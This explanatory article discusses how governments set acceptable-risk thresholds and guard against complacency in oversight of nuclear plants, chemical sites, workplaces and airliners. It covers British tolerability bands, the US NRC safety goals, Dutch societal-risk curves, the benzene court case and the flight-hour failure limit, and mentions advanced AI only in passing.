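# Acceptable-risk thresholds and complacency in the governance of high-consequence technology

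## What acceptable-risk thresholds, oversight and complacency mean

An acceptable-risk threshold is a stated level of risk above which an authority will not let an activity go ahead without further safety measures. Governments set such thresholds for technologies whose accidents are rare but can kill many people at once, such as nuclear reactors, airliners, rockets and chemical plants. The threshold is usually a probability, for example the chance per year that a plant kills the person living closest to it. Once a threshold is set, somebody has to estimate the technology's actual risk and compare it with the threshold, and keep doing so through years when nothing goes wrong and the effort looks wasted. Lawmakers and companies now face a similar task with advanced AI, which has a much shorter accident record.

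Much of the vocabulary comes from British nuclear regulation. In 1986 Sir Frank Layfield, who had led the public inquiry into the Sizewell B reactor, recommended that the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), then the licensing authority for British reactors, publish guidelines on how much risk is tolerable. HSE did so in *The tolerability of risk from nuclear power stations* (revised 1992), which distinguishes between "acceptable" and "tolerable", words most people use interchangeably. A risk is acceptable if people are prepared to take it more or less as it is. It is tolerable if they will live with it for some benefit, on the understanding that somebody keeps it under review and reduces it where possible. Most of what governments loosely call "acceptable risk" is tolerable risk in this sense, so it carries a commitment to continued attention.

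### Risk and its units

In everyday speech, "risk" can mean how likely something bad is or how bad it would be, but regulators need both. For HSE, a statement of risk has to specify a harmful event, its probability over some period or in some situation, and its severity. Multiplying probability by severity gives a single figure, which HSE calls detriment and other fields call expected loss. By that measure, a 1 in 10 yearly chance of killing one person equals a 1 in 10,000 yearly chance of killing a thousand, because both come to 0.1 deaths a year. Few people treat them as equal. One very large accident also ruins land, disrupts political life and raises the question of who was responsible. HSE preferred a table of outcomes, each with its own probability, to a single total.

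A probability also means little without its unit. HSE put the chance of death in solo rock climbing at 1 in 25,000 per hour. At that rate, someone who climbs alone for five hours every weekend, or 260 hours a year, has about a 1 in 100 chance of dying each year.

The same mistake is easy to make in engineering. Suppose a rule allows a 1 in 10,000 chance of a fatal accident but doesn't specify what period or activity that chance covers. If the chance is *p* for each unit of activity, and a year contains *n* independent units, the chance of at least one accident in the year is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*, which is close to *n* × *p* when that product is small.

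| The rule allows 1 in 10,000 per … | Activity in a year | Chance of at least one accident in the year |
|---|---|---|
| plant per year | 1 plant | 1 in 10,000 |
| plant per year | 35 plants | about 1 in 290 |
| launch | 20 launches | about 1 in 500 |
| flight hour | 1 airliner flying 3,000 hours | about 1 in 4 |

Britain had roughly 35 power reactors in 1992, while the launch and flight-hour figures are round numbers for illustration. A rule that is strict for reactors would not make sense for airliners.

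HSE changed its position on whether to limit risk for each nuclear plant or for the whole fleet. Its 1988 edition suggested a limit for an entire programme of reactors. In 1992 it applied the limit to each plant instead, because nobody knew how risky future designs would be and because proposals would come up for decision one at a time. That is understandable, but a per-plant limit does not cap the national risk, which grows with every new plant even if each one complies.

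### Individual and societal risk

Individual risk is the yearly probability that an activity kills a particular person, who is usually hypothetical. An analyst places this person at a given distance from a plant, works out how often each important failure would happen, how much material would escape, where the wind would carry it and what harm it would do there, and then adds up the results. The choice of person matters a great deal. HSE gives the example of hang-gliding, where a national average is meaningless because most people never do it. Among people who do, the chance of death was about 1 in 670 a year.

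Societal risk is the yearly probability that one accident kills at least a given number of people. The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), Britain's current nuclear regulator, uses 100 deaths, immediate or eventual, as that number in the consultation draft of its *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities* (2026). Two sites can have the same individual risk but very different societal risk. If one of two identical plants has ten neighbours and the other is at the edge of a city, the nearest neighbour may face the same risk at both, but the worst accident at the city plant could kill thousands. A regulator that considered only individual risk would have no reason to prefer the less populated site.

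A count of deaths is a proxy for societal risk, by which HSE meant the whole harm to society, including lost land, lost electricity and public fear. HSE conceded that nobody could yet add these harms up, so it chose one large accident as a reference point and compared its probability with those of other disasters, such as a tide overtopping the Thames Barrier.

### Limits and targets

A limit is a level that nobody may exceed. A target is a level to aim at, and an operator who misses it must explain why or do more work. British practice for hazards such as radiation uses both. HSE says employers must keep exposure below a fixed level, even if doing so puts them out of business, and must also reduce the risk further as far as is reasonably practicable (ALARP). For people who work with radiation, ONR guidance sets a legal limit of 20 millisieverts (a unit of radiation dose) a year and an objective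 of 1.

The labels for thresholds are less stable than the definitions, and they are a poor guide to how binding a threshold is. It is better to ask what happens to an operator who fails to meet it. Risktec's *The new safety assessment principles*, a consultancy's account of an earlier revision, records that British nuclear inspectors renamed their "Basic Safety Limit" a "Basic Safety Level". An operator with an extremely robust argument could then exceed it, except where the law fixed the number. Under the 2026 draft, ONR still calls risk above that level unacceptable, but an old plant may keep running there if its operator shows that no reasonably practicable improvement exists in the short term and has a plan to reduce the risk.

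### The cycle in which a threshold works

A number in a policy document protects nobody until people act on it. The sequence is much the same across industries, and British nuclear licensing shows it clearly:

1. An authority picks a level of risk.
2. Engineers turn the level into requirements, such as how rarely a cooling system may fail and how many independent back-ups it needs.
3. Somebody estimates the risk of the actual design, for complex plants by a probabilistic risk assessment, which builds up the chance of an accident from the failure rates of parts. The operator puts the result into a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the plant is safe enough.
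4. Somebody decides whether to proceed. A British operator may not start building a reactor without a licence, and later steps need the inspectors' consent.
5. The operator and the authority watch the plant in operation. In 1992 British reactors shut down every two years for inspection and could not restart until inspectors agreed.
6. Investigators examine accidents and near misses, events that could have become accidents but did not.
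7. The authority revises the level, or the method of estimating risk, and the cycle starts again.

Complacency is least likely in steps 1 and 2 when a technology is new, because people are then arguing about the danger. It mostly sets in once the technology is operating, most obviously in step 5, when tests become less frequent or inspectors stop following up small faults. The estimate from step 3 can also go out of date. ONR expects operators to update a safety case to account for ageing equipment, incidents, new research and changes in the surroundings, and an operator who neglects this is left with an estimate that no longer describes the plant. Step 4 is repeated at every restart or launch, and a decision made fifty times can become a formality. In step 6, staff may file near misses as routine. In step 7, the authority may postpone a review because nothing seems to call for one, or relax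 the level because of a clean record alone.

### Complacency as something one can test

The word "complacency" has a bad reputation among people who study accidents. SKYbrary's *Complacency*, an entry in an online aviation safety reference, defines it as self-satisfaction combined with unawareness of danger, then gives most of its space to the critics. They object that the term swaps one label for another ("overconfidence", "low index of suspicion") without naming any behaviour an observer could look for. Nobody can prove such a diagnosis wrong, so investigators can find complacency wherever they like. *Complacency*, an article by the consultancy Aerossurance, quotes the researchers Moray and Inagaki, who wrote in 2000 that calling behaviour complacent means blaming the operator "for failure to detect signals".

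These objections are valid against loose use of the word "complacency". An error before an accident does not show that anyone was complacent. At Three Mile Island in 1979, the operators misread their instruments and shut off the emergency cooling. HSE treats this as a serious misunderstanding of the plant, the kind of error people often make with the best of intentions.

The critics in SKYbrary allow for a stricter meaning, in which a person is complacent if they check something less often than is optimal, given how quickly it can change. Missing a signal does not by itself prove complacency, since someone who checks at the optimal rate can still miss a faint one. The optimal rate is very hard to define, but it can be done in a laboratory. *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* assigns a penalty to each way of dividing attention among the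 tasks of a flight simulation, one of them automated, and derives the best strategy. That strategy was the same however reliable the automation was. Yet people whose automation was constantly and highly reliable monitored in a way that carried a higher penalty, which is a measurable form of what is loosely called complacency.

A regulator has no such cost function for its own work, so the practical alternative is to compare an organisation with its own past. An organisation is complacent if it has become less vigilant without a drop in the actual danger that would justify it. In the research reviewed in *Vigilance and Target Detection*, vigilance means the ability to stay alert over long periods, and people are bad at this when the signals they are waiting for are rare. An organisation's vigilance shows in how often its staff test equipment, investigate alarms and report faults.

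Testing for complacency therefore requires measuring vigilance and danger separately. Danger has to be measured using evidence such as the condition of the equipment, the quantity of hazardous material, the number of people exposed and the rate of near misses. A lack of accidents is not enough, because even thirty years without a disaster hardly helps to distinguish a plant from one that is ten times safer. A plant with a 1 in 1,000 yearly chance of disaster has a 97% chance of getting through thirty years without one, and the safer plant has a 99.7% chance.

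This definition has gaps. An organisation that was careless from the start has not become less vigilant, and neither has one that keeps its checks constant while its plant decays, even though the risk to its neighbours grows. An organisation may also reduce its checks because past practice was excessive. A fall in checking is therefore a reason to look for a justification, and it shows complacency only if there is none.

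### Oversight as something one can count

Oversight is what an authority does to check and enforce safety, as opposed to what its officials say about it. Most oversight can be measured by counting staff, inspections, days on site, prosecutions, fines and shutdown orders. HSE reported that in 1992 it had about 4,500 employees. About 30% of its nuclear inspectorate worked on site inspection, and each site inspector aimed to spend at least a quarter of their time at the plant, in visits of two or three days. Operators had to log and report every unauthorised release of radioactivity, however small.

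Oversight also depends on an inspector's powers, since one who can only advise is less effective than one who can refuse permission. HSE's inspectors could withhold consent for an operation, require approval of an operator's arrangements, and direct an operator to take a particular action. HSE could also decide on licences without interference from government departments or the industry, unless a minister gave it a specific direction.

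No single count can show whether oversight has become complacent. Fewer inspections may mean neglect or an improved site. In its 2025/26 report, ONR says it returned Devonport Royal Dockyard to routine attention and moved the Hartlepool nuclear site up to "significantly enhanced" attention to force improvements. Visits to Devonport could therefore fall without anyone having grown careless. Weakening oversight is harder to spot when an agency keeps up its number of inspections while its experienced staff leave or its powers shrink.

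### Deciding to accept more risk

Authorities sometimes loosen a standard on purpose, which differs from complacency even when the effect on inspections looks similar. Britain was making such a decision in 2026. The Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce's *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025* (2025), a report to the prime minister by a panel under John Fingleton, named risk aversion as one of three regulatory causes of high cost and delay in the nuclear sector. The government had asked the panel for radical reforms that would not compromise safety. The Office for Nuclear Regulation's *Nuclear industry and public invited to shape new regulatory principles* (2026) presents the revision of its assessment principles partly as a response to the review.

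The main change that ONR (2026) proposes in its July consultation document is to the point at which inspectors stop asking for more safety improvements. ONR would rename this point from "Basic Safety Objective" to "Regulatory Focus Level" and raise several of its values. For a person living off the site, the level for normal operation would rise from 0.02 to 0.1 millisieverts a year. The legal limit, which ONR guidance gives as 1 millisievert, comes from separate regulations. Below the new level, inspectors "should not seek additional safety improvements", even where some are technically possible.

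Oversight of very small doses would therefore shrink, although ONR does not claim that those doses have become less harmful. This is not complacency, because ONR made the choice openly and gave reasons that critics can challenge. It published the old and new figures side by side, explained its grounds (among them the doses around existing sites and how accurately anyone can measure them), and invited objections until 18 September 2026. It plans to publish the final text by the end of the year and to update the risk framework once a government expert panel on tolerable nuclear risk has reported. The decision may still be wrong. ONR also says that it wants to enable growth, and a critic may suspect that this weighed more than the dosimetry.

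Accepting a risk is harder to distinguish from complacency when an operator asks for a temporary exception. ONR's draft accepts that a plant may sometimes need to run at higher risk for a while, for instance to carry out an unusual repair, provided that the operator assesses and justifies the risk. It also warns inspectors about operators who repeatedly extend the period because they have not finished the work. Even if the operator justifies each extension, the plant can end up running for years at a level of risk that nobody decided to accept.

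## How governments choose a level of acceptable risk

An authority cannot choose an acceptable level of risk by measurement alone. Engineers may estimate that a plant has a 1 in 100,000 chance each year of killing its nearest neighbour. Whether that is too high depends on what people think they owe the neighbour, what the plant is good for and what a safer one would cost.

*Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001), by Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), sorts the reasons regulators give for their decisions about risk into three kinds. Some regulators start from equity, the principle that everyone has a right to a minimum of protection, whatever it costs. Some weigh costs against benefits. Others ask only whether the operator uses the best available technology. HSE found problems with using any of these alone. Equity rules tend to make analysts assume unrealistic worst cases, cost-benefit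 rules set no limit on the risk to any one person, and a pure technology rule could require furniture workshops to be as clean as medicines factories. Most of the thresholds below combine equity with cost-benefit criteria.

Legislators often let an agency choose the acceptable level of risk. In 1954, the US Congress required nuclear plants to provide "adequate protection" but didn't define the term. Behrens and Özcan compared the nuclear, food, pharmaceutical and aviation industries in *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds*. They found a common division of labour in which agencies define the acceptable level and companies must show that they meet it.

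### Comparison with risks people already bear

In 1969 the engineer Chauncey Starr proposed that governments could infer the acceptable level of risk from people's behaviour. In his *Science* paper, "Social Benefit versus Technological Risk", he assumed that society had reached a rough balance between risk and benefit by trial and error. If so, accident statistics show what risks people accept. Starr estimated deaths per hour of exposure for activities such as flying, driving and hunting, and compared them with the money people spent on each activity or earned from it. He concluded that the public accepts risks about 1,000 times greater from voluntary activities than from involuntary ones with the same benefit. He also found that the accepted risk rises with roughly the cube of the benefit, so people would accept about eight times the risk for twice the benefit.

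Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and colleagues replied to Starr in 1978 with "How Safe Is Safe Enough?". They asked 76 members of the League of Women Voters and their spouses in Oregon to rate 30 activities and technologies for risk, benefit and how much safer each ought to be. The participants thought most of them were too dangerous as they stood, which undercuts Starr's assumption that people accept whatever risks they currently live with. They agreed with him that it is acceptable for more beneficial activities to carry more risk. But their judgements also varied with dread, unfamiliarity and the potential for catastrophe, which death rates do not measure.

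Starr's method works only if people know the risks and could have chosen otherwise. A commuter who drives because there is no bus reveals little about what risk they find acceptable. The questionnaire let respondents say that everything should be safer without giving anything up in return, and it surveyed only seventy-six people, all from one civic organisation. The exchange gave regulators good reasons to treat imposed and dreaded risks more strictly, but no numerical threshold for acceptable risk.

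The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) had to set a level of acceptable risk after the Three Mile Island accident. *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy* is the NRC's history of how it did so. In 1981 Starr suggested an upper bound of 1 in 10,000 a year, about the level of the routine risks of living, and a design target of 1 in 100 million, about a hundredth of the smallest risk from natural hazards. Like Starr, the Commission compared nuclear risk with existing risks. Its 1986 policy statement has two qualitative goals. Nuclear plants should add no significant risk to any individual's life and health, and their risk to society should be comparable to or less than that of other ways of generating electricity, without adding significantly to other risks.

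Two numerical objectives go with these goals. For an average person living within a mile of the plant, the risk of prompt death from a reactor accident should not exceed 0.1% of the risk of prompt death from all other accidents. For the population within ten miles, the risk of fatal cancer from the plant should not exceed 0.1% of the cancer risk from all other causes. The usual working figures for the United States of the 1980s are 5 accidental deaths per 10,000 people a year and 2 cancer deaths per 1,000, which gives:

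- prompt death: 0.001 × 5 in 10,000 = 5 in 10 million a year
- fatal cancer: 0.001 × 2 in 1,000 = 2 in 1 million a year

The distances matter as much as the percentage. The Commission first proposed averaging the cancer risk over everyone within 50 miles, an area 25 times as large as the ten-mile circle. Most people in that area would receive little radiation, so including them would have made the average understate the risk to those close by.

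The Commission explained that 0.1% was low enough for neighbours to have no special concern about the plant, and added that a risk above that level would not necessarily be significant. This judgement is defensible, but a commission with different members could have defended a figure several times higher or lower. Because the threshold is a percentage of the background accident risk, it also rises and falls with that risk. If more Americans die of drug overdoses, many of which count as accidents, a literal recalculation would raise the permitted risk of death from reactors.

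The objectives leave out some risks. In its 1983 trial version, the Commission excluded sabotage because it saw no basis for measuring that risk, and promised to keep it very low by other means. The cancer objective also does not limit societal risk, although it refers to a population. The NRC's Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards pointed out in 1985 that the objective ignores how many people an accident affects.

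These goals are also less binding than outsiders tend to assume. NRC staff later described the 1986 statement as "not a regulation". The Commission said the goals did not replace its rules and should not be the sole basis for a licensing decision. It used them mainly to judge whether the rules were strict enough. Behrens and Özcan nevertheless describe the related American targets for reactor damage as something operators must demonstrate.

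### Bands with a cost test

Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) set two risk thresholds with a band between them. HSE regards risks above the upper threshold as unacceptable whatever the benefits, except in unusual circumstances. That threshold is a 1 in 1,000 chance of death a year for workers, and 1 in 10,000 for members of the public who have a risk imposed on them "in the wider ...". The lower threshold is 1 in a million a year for both groups, and HSE calls risks below it "broadly acceptable". It justified the lower threshold by comparison, as the Americans did. Averaged over a lifetime, people face about a 1 in 100 chance of death each year from all causes, which is 10,000 times greater.

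A risk between the two limits is tolerable only if it is as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP). The test comes from a 1949 court case about a coal mine, in which the judges held that an employer may refuse a precaution only if its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk it removes.

Suppose a chemical site has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of an accident that would kill ten people. New valves would reduce the chance to 1 in 100,000 for the site's remaining thirty years. The expected number of deaths they prevent is 10 × 0.00009 × 30, or 0.027. HSE's benchmark in 2001 for preventing one death was about £1 million, a figure it took from the appraisal of road schemes, so the valves are worth £27,000. Under an ordinary cost-benefit test, the operator could refuse to pay more than that. Under ALARP, the operator can refuse only by showing that the cost is grossly disproportionate to the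 benefit. If an inspector sets that threshold at ten times the benefit, the operator must pay up to £270,000. HSE has never fixed one factor for all cases. It expects operators and inspectors to argue it from the circumstances, which makes ALARP flexible but hard for an outsider to check.

Below the lower line, HSE would not usually press for more precautions, but the law still requires any that are reasonably practicable. In the United States, the NRC proposed something similar in 1982. It would keep asking for improvements even where risk was already below its numerical guidelines, as long as they cost less than $1,000 per person-rem averted (a rem is a unit of radiation dose, equal to 10 millisieverts). An industry group wanted a limit of $100, which it equated with $1 million per life saved. By that conversion, the Commission's figure comes to about $10 million per life. In the 1983 trial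 version, the Commission confined the cost test mainly to plants that missed a goal, and in 1986 it left the test out of the policy statement.

HSE's upper limits matter less in practice than their prominence suggests. HSE based them on the activities that are hardest to control, and wrote that they "rarely bite". In 1999/2000 the yearly death rate was 1 in 12,984 in farming, forestry and fishing (excluding sea fishing) and 1 in 21,438 in construction. Even British farm work was therefore about thirteen times safer than the limit for workers of 1 in 1,000, so an employer deserves little credit for staying below it. Averages can also hide higher risks to particular groups. Gas killed about 1 person in 1.5 million a year in the late 1990s, which is below the broadly acceptable line. HSE still took enforcement action, because some landlords were skipping cheap safety checks and putting their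 tenants, often young people, at risk.

Public feeling can lead a government to regulate a risk more strictly than the death rate alone would justify. Britain introduced licences for commercial adventure centres after four young people died on a canoeing trip in Lyme Bay in 1993. The historic death rate was low, and the government normally reserved licensing for hazards such as explosives and nuclear plants, but the public consultation had shown that people expected a very high standard of care from anyone who takes children on such trips.

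HSE calls its figures guidelines to be used with common sense. Its inspectors apply the same three regions to major chemical sites under HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH* (COMAH is the British regime for major accident hazards). Industry also uses the figures widely, but not always well, according to the consultants Stanley, Nicholls and colleagues in *Risk tolerability targets; misconceived, misunderstood and misapplied*.

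### Stricter limits for larger accidents

Limits on individual risk all have the gap that the Advisory Committee noticed, so some governments also set a limit for the accident as a whole. HSE regards the risk from a single major industrial site as intolerable if an accident that kills 50 or more people is likely to happen there more often than once in 5,000 years. The figure comes from Canvey Island on the Thames, where a cluster of industrial installations stood close to people's homes. Parliament discussed the risk, the operators made improvements, and ministers judged the remaining risk to be just tolerable. Officials were applying Starr's method to a single case, using a risk that politicians had already accepted as the standard for other sites. HSE warns against applying the limit to very different hazards, such as burst dams or crushes in stadiums.

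Dutch planners went further and made the limit depend on the number of deaths. For decades, their guide value for the yearly chance that an accident at a hazardous site would kill *N* or more people was 0.001 divided by *N* squared, where *N* is at least ten.

| Deaths in one accident | Guide value per year | Guide value × deaths |
|---|---|---|
| 10 or more | 0.001 / 100 = 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
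| 100 or more | 0.001 / 10,000 = 1 in 10 million | 1 in 100,000 |
| 1,000 or more | 0.001 / 1,000,000 = 1 in 1 billion | 1 in 1 million |

A planner who cared only about expected deaths would require an accident that kills ten times as many people to be ten times rarer, and the last column would be the same in every row. Dividing by *N* squared requires it to be a hundred times rarer. The formula therefore allows only a hundredth as many expected deaths from an accident that kills a thousand people as from one that kills ten.

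At 50 deaths, the Dutch formula gives 1 in 2.5 million a year, which is 500 times stricter than the British figure. Some of the difference arises because the two figures serve different purposes. HSE's figure is a ceiling for existing industry, and risks below it must still satisfy ALARP. The Dutch figure was a guide for planning decisions, which local authorities could exceed if they gave their reasons.

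The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards proposed a much milder penalty in 1980, a risk-aversion coefficient of 1.2 for early deaths. If the coefficient is used as an exponent on the number of deaths, as is usual, a thousand deaths in one accident count as about 4,000. An accident that killed ten times as many people would then have to be about 16 times rarer. The Commission did not include even this milder penalty in its numerical objectives.

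The choice of these exponents is disputed. Giving extra weight to large accidents is a crude way to include harms that a death toll leaves out. But an authority that spends its money on preventing the rarest catastrophes will prevent fewer deaths in total than one that spends it wherever a pound saves the most lives, and people who die in small accidents lose just as much. A steep formula also demands chances so small that no accident record could confirm them, because nobody can observe a site for a billion years.

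### What a court will accept as significant

American agencies have to defend their thresholds in court. In 1978 the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) lowered the limit for benzene in workplace air from 10 parts per million to 1. Benzene causes leukaemia, and OSHA's policy was to limit exposure to carcinogens with no known safe level to the lowest feasible amount. The oil industry sued, and the Supreme Court struck down the new limit by five votes to four in *Industrial Union Department v. American Petroleum Institute* (1980).

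Justice John Paul Stevens wrote for a plurality of four that "safe" does not mean free of risk, and that OSHA had to find that an existing limit left workers at significant risk before tightening it. He wrote that nobody could call a one-in-a-billion chance of fatal cancer from a drink of chlorinated water significant, but that a reasonable person might well consider a one-in-a-thousand chance of death from regularly breathing petrol vapour significant. Stevens added that the requirement was no "mathematical straitjacket", but OSHA has since treated a risk of 1 in 1,000 over a working life as a benchmark.

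Thurgood Marshall objected in dissent that the statute did not require the agency to establish a significant risk before acting. He also worried that such a requirement would leave workers to bear the danger for as long as the science stayed unclear. Later events give him some support. Workers went without the limit of 1 part per million for seven years, until OSHA reissued it in 1987, this time with a risk estimate that justified it by a wide margin. The agency calculated about 95 extra leukaemia deaths per 1,000 workers over a working life at the old limit and 10 per 1,000 at the new one.

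The court's benzene threshold determines when an agency may start to regulate, but it does not cap the risk that remains afterwards. The new limit still left workers with an estimated risk of 10 deaths per 1,000, ten times the benchmark, and it was lawful because OSHA judged that industry could not feasibly do better.

### The values side by side

| Threshold | Value | Unit | Role |
|---|---|---|---|
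| US nuclear goal, prompt death | about 5 in 10 million | per person per year, within 1 mile | goal |
| US nuclear goal, fatal cancer | about 2 in 1 million | per person per year, within 10 miles | goal |
| UK, workers | 1 in 1,000 | per person per year | upper limit |
| UK, public | 1 in 10,000 | per person per year | upper limit |
| UK, "broadly acceptable" | 1 in 1 million | per person per year | point where pressure eases |
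| UK, 50 or more deaths | 1 in 5,000 | per site per year | upper limit |
| Netherlands, 100 or more deaths | 1 in 10 million | per site per year | planning guide |
| US benzene benchmark | 1 in 1,000 | per worker per 45-year working life | trigger for regulation |

The two entries of 1 in 1,000 differ by a factor of 45, because OSHA's figure covers a 45-year working life and HSE's covers one year. A British worker who spent 45 years exactly at HSE's limit would have about a 4% chance of dying from the job. The one-in-a-billion figure for catastrophic failures in airliners uses another unit, the flight hour.

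Much of the remaining spread disappears when we compare thresholds that serve the same purpose. The closest British equivalent to the American goals is the 1 in a million line, which falls between the two American objectives. The American goal for prompt death is 200 times stricter than the British limit for the public, but that compares a goal with a limit. Regulators in both countries seem to have nearly the same idea of a negligible risk. They disagree more about what to do with risks above that level.

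Some differences are deliberate. Workers are paid for the risk, usually know about it and can in principle leave, while a plant's neighbours may gain only a share of the electricity supply. For this reason, HSE's limit for the public is ten times stricter than its limit for workers, though this is far less than the factor of 1,000 that Starr found between voluntary and involuntary risks. Benefits and the character of the hazard also matter. In the 1992 tolerability document that ONR now publishes, HSE wrote that people accept some hazards more readily than others, and that the nuclear limits need not apply elsewhere. The size of the worst accident explains the Dutch formula. HSE is also quicker to advise against new houses beside a chemical plant than to demand changes where houses already stand, because refusing permission is comparatively cheap.

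### Whether a threshold can be too strict

Every threshold discussed so far could do harm by being too strict. In 1980 the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards used an estimate that pollution from a coal plant kills between 10 and 200 people for every 10 billion kilowatt hours, which is what a 1,000-megawatt plant generates in about fourteen months at full output. For a nuclear plant it proposed a goal of fewer than two cancer deaths for the same amount of electricity. On those figures, if a rule keeps a reactor from opening and a coal plant runs in its place, at least eight more people die every fourteen months, and perhaps nearly two hundred. A regulator that considers only the risks of the plant under review can therefore make the public less safe. The argument depends on what replaces the reactor, and it is much weaker where the alternative is wind or solar power.

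President Donald Trump made a version of this case when he signed *Executive Order 14300* (2025) on 23 May 2025. The order's opening section, as printed in the Federal Register's *Ordering the Reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2025), presents nuclear energy as a way to free the United States from dependence on geopolitical rivals. The order requires the NRC to adopt rules that give it 18 months to decide on a new reactor and one year to decide whether an existing one may keep running. The NRC must also cut staff as part of a reorganisation.

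The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) relies on the linear no-threshold model, which holds that cancer risk is proportional to radiation dose all the way down to zero. By the standard estimate of about a 5% risk of fatal cancer per sievert, one millisievert adds a risk of about 1 in 20,000. Under this model any reduction in dose lowers the risk, so American radiation rules also require doses to be "as low as reasonably achievable" (ALARA), a principle similar to ALARP. Trump's order says such models lack a "sound scientific basis" and produce irrational results, such as protection against doses below natural levels. It tells the NRC to reconsider both the model and ALARA, and to consider fixed limits instead.

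The average American receives about 3 millisieverts of radiation a year from natural sources, and the American limit on public exposure from a licensed operation is 1 millisievert a year, so the complaint is numerically correct. But the limit applies to the radiation a plant adds, and natural radiation may itself cause some cancers. The 1986 safety goals also limit added risk, capping it at a thousandth of the background risk. Anyone who finds it irrational to regulate a risk smaller than nature's would also have to reject those goals and most of the limits in the table.

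It is harder to establish whether the model is true at low doses. About one American in five dies of cancer. To detect an extra risk of 1 in 20,000 against that background, researchers would have to compare two otherwise similar groups of roughly half a billion people each. That comparison is not feasible, though evidence from cells and from people exposed to higher doses can make one model more plausible than another. Regulators therefore have to decide whether they would rather overestimate or underestimate the risk. HSE says that its framework favours safety when the evidence is uncertain.

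Critics of the order point out that the Commission had already considered this argument. Beyond Nuclear (2025), an anti-nuclear group, noted in comments to the NRC that petitioners asked in 2015 for an end to the linear model, and that three commissioners voted to refuse in 2021 on the advice of their staff. The Committee to Bridge the Gap (2025), another advocacy group, warned that the order could lead to public exposures 100 to 1,000 times higher than the rules permit today, and it expects radiation at that level to cause cancer in four out of five people exposed. This warning is about a possible future limit, and the cancer figure would apply only to people who received doses at that limit, probably for many years. Plants normally keep their neighbours' doses far below what the law allows.

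The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Will Politics Put More People's Health at Risk from Radiation Exposure?* offers a more measured defence of the simple linear model and the "reasonably achievable" standard. It concedes that the model describes an average population, so it would be too lenient for people who are unusually sensitive to radiation, and that no law defines "reasonably achievable", so the regulated institutions often interpret it for themselves. It argues for keeping both because government and industry have agreed for decades that nothing better is available. This does not answer the complaint about cost, but it puts the burden on those who want a replacement to specify one and provide evidence for it.

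The order did not by itself change any dose limit. The limits are in the Commission's regulations and remain in force until it adopts new ones, which Trump ordered it to do by late November 2026. Draft rules were due in February 2026. That month, Greenwald (2026) argued in *Reconsidering US Radiation Protection Framework Under Executive Order 14300* that any changes should follow the best available science and a process that keeps the public's trust, because the United States could otherwise lose its reputation for nuclear safety. She was writing for the Nuclear Innovation Alliance, which wants the country to lead the world in nuclear energy.

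Unlike the dose limits, the licensing deadlines and staff cuts leave the level of acceptable risk unchanged, but they reduce the time and staff available to check whether a reactor meets it. The public loses nothing if the NRC's reviews were slow because of needless paperwork, but if they were slow because the analysis is difficult, the Commission could license reactors that do not meet its own goals.

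## How a risk threshold becomes a design requirement and how compliance is shown

Before engineers can use a risk threshold such as a limit on deaths per year, somebody has to divide it among all the systems that could cause a fatal accident, so that each designer knows how rarely their own system may fail. The designer then has to show that the system meets that figure, which is difficult when the permitted failures are so rare that no test is likely to produce one.

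### One in a billion per flight hour

The best-known figure of this kind is the limit for catastrophic failures in airliners, meaning failures that would kill several people and usually destroy the aircraft. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies airliners in the United States, gives the history of the figure in an advisory circular, *System Design and Analysis* (2024). The figure goes back to the British authority that certified Concorde, which reasoned roughly as follows:

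1. Severe accidents happen about once per million flight hours.
2. About a tenth of them result from the design of the aircraft's systems, so those systems should cause no more than one severe accident per 10 million hours.
3. An airliner has no more than 100 different system failures that could be catastrophic.
4. If they share the allowance equally, each may occur at most once per billion flight hours.

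The British authority took the last two steps because adding up every hazard on the aircraft had proved impractical. The FAA adopted the scheme in 1982 and still uses the same values. It also sets looser limits for less serious failures:

| Effect of the failure | Permitted chance per flight hour, roughly |
|---|---|
| Minor: slightly more work for the crew | 1 in 1,000 |
| Major: much smaller safety margin, possible injuries | 1 in 100,000 |
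| Hazardous: serious or fatal injuries to a few people | 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic: multiple deaths | 1 in 1 billion |

The inputs to the derivation are less certain than the result makes them appear. The one-tenth share was a rough estimate, and the figure of 100 failures was an assumption that made the division easy. If an airliner had 300 such failures, each exactly at its limit, its systems would cause three times as many accidents as the British authority intended.

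The limit of a one-in-a-billion chance per hour is also less extreme than it sounds. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, cite a calculation for a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years. A type of failure at that limit has about a 10% chance of happening at least once in that time. If all 100 possible types of catastrophic failure were at the limit, the fleet would have about ten such accidents.

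Alongside its one-in-a-billion limit, the FAA has kept an older rule that no single failure may be catastrophic, however unlikely. The limit therefore applies mostly to combinations of failures. A calculated result below the limit is not enough if experience shows that the failure can happen.

The limit also affects how often mechanics check parts. Suppose a catastrophe requires two failures, and one of them, in a backup pump, can go unnoticed for many flights. The FAA accepts a design in which the chance that the hidden fault is present stays below 1 in 1,000. The other failure may then happen at most once per million hours, because 1/1,000 × 1/1,000,000 is one in a billion. If the backup pump fails once per 100,000 hours on average, mechanics have to check it every 100 hours. An airline that checked it only every 1,000 hours would make the catastrophe about ten times more likely.

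Regulators have extended the figure to aircraft that did not exist when the British authority chose it. According to the International Federation of Airworthiness, the European regulator plans to apply it to electric air taxis that carry passengers over cities. That may be a sensible level of safety, but air taxis have different systems from Concorde and no accident record from which to derive a share.

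### Reactors and rockets

The American health goals for reactors limit a neighbour's added risk of prompt death and of cancer. They are hard to apply to a design because an analyst would have to model the weather, the evacuation and the health of the people exposed. The NRC therefore uses two simpler guidelines for existing plants. The chance of core damage, in which the fuel overheats and breaks down, should be below about 1 in 10,000 per reactor per year. The chance of a large early release, in which radioactive material escapes before the neighbours can leave, should be below about 1 in 100,000.

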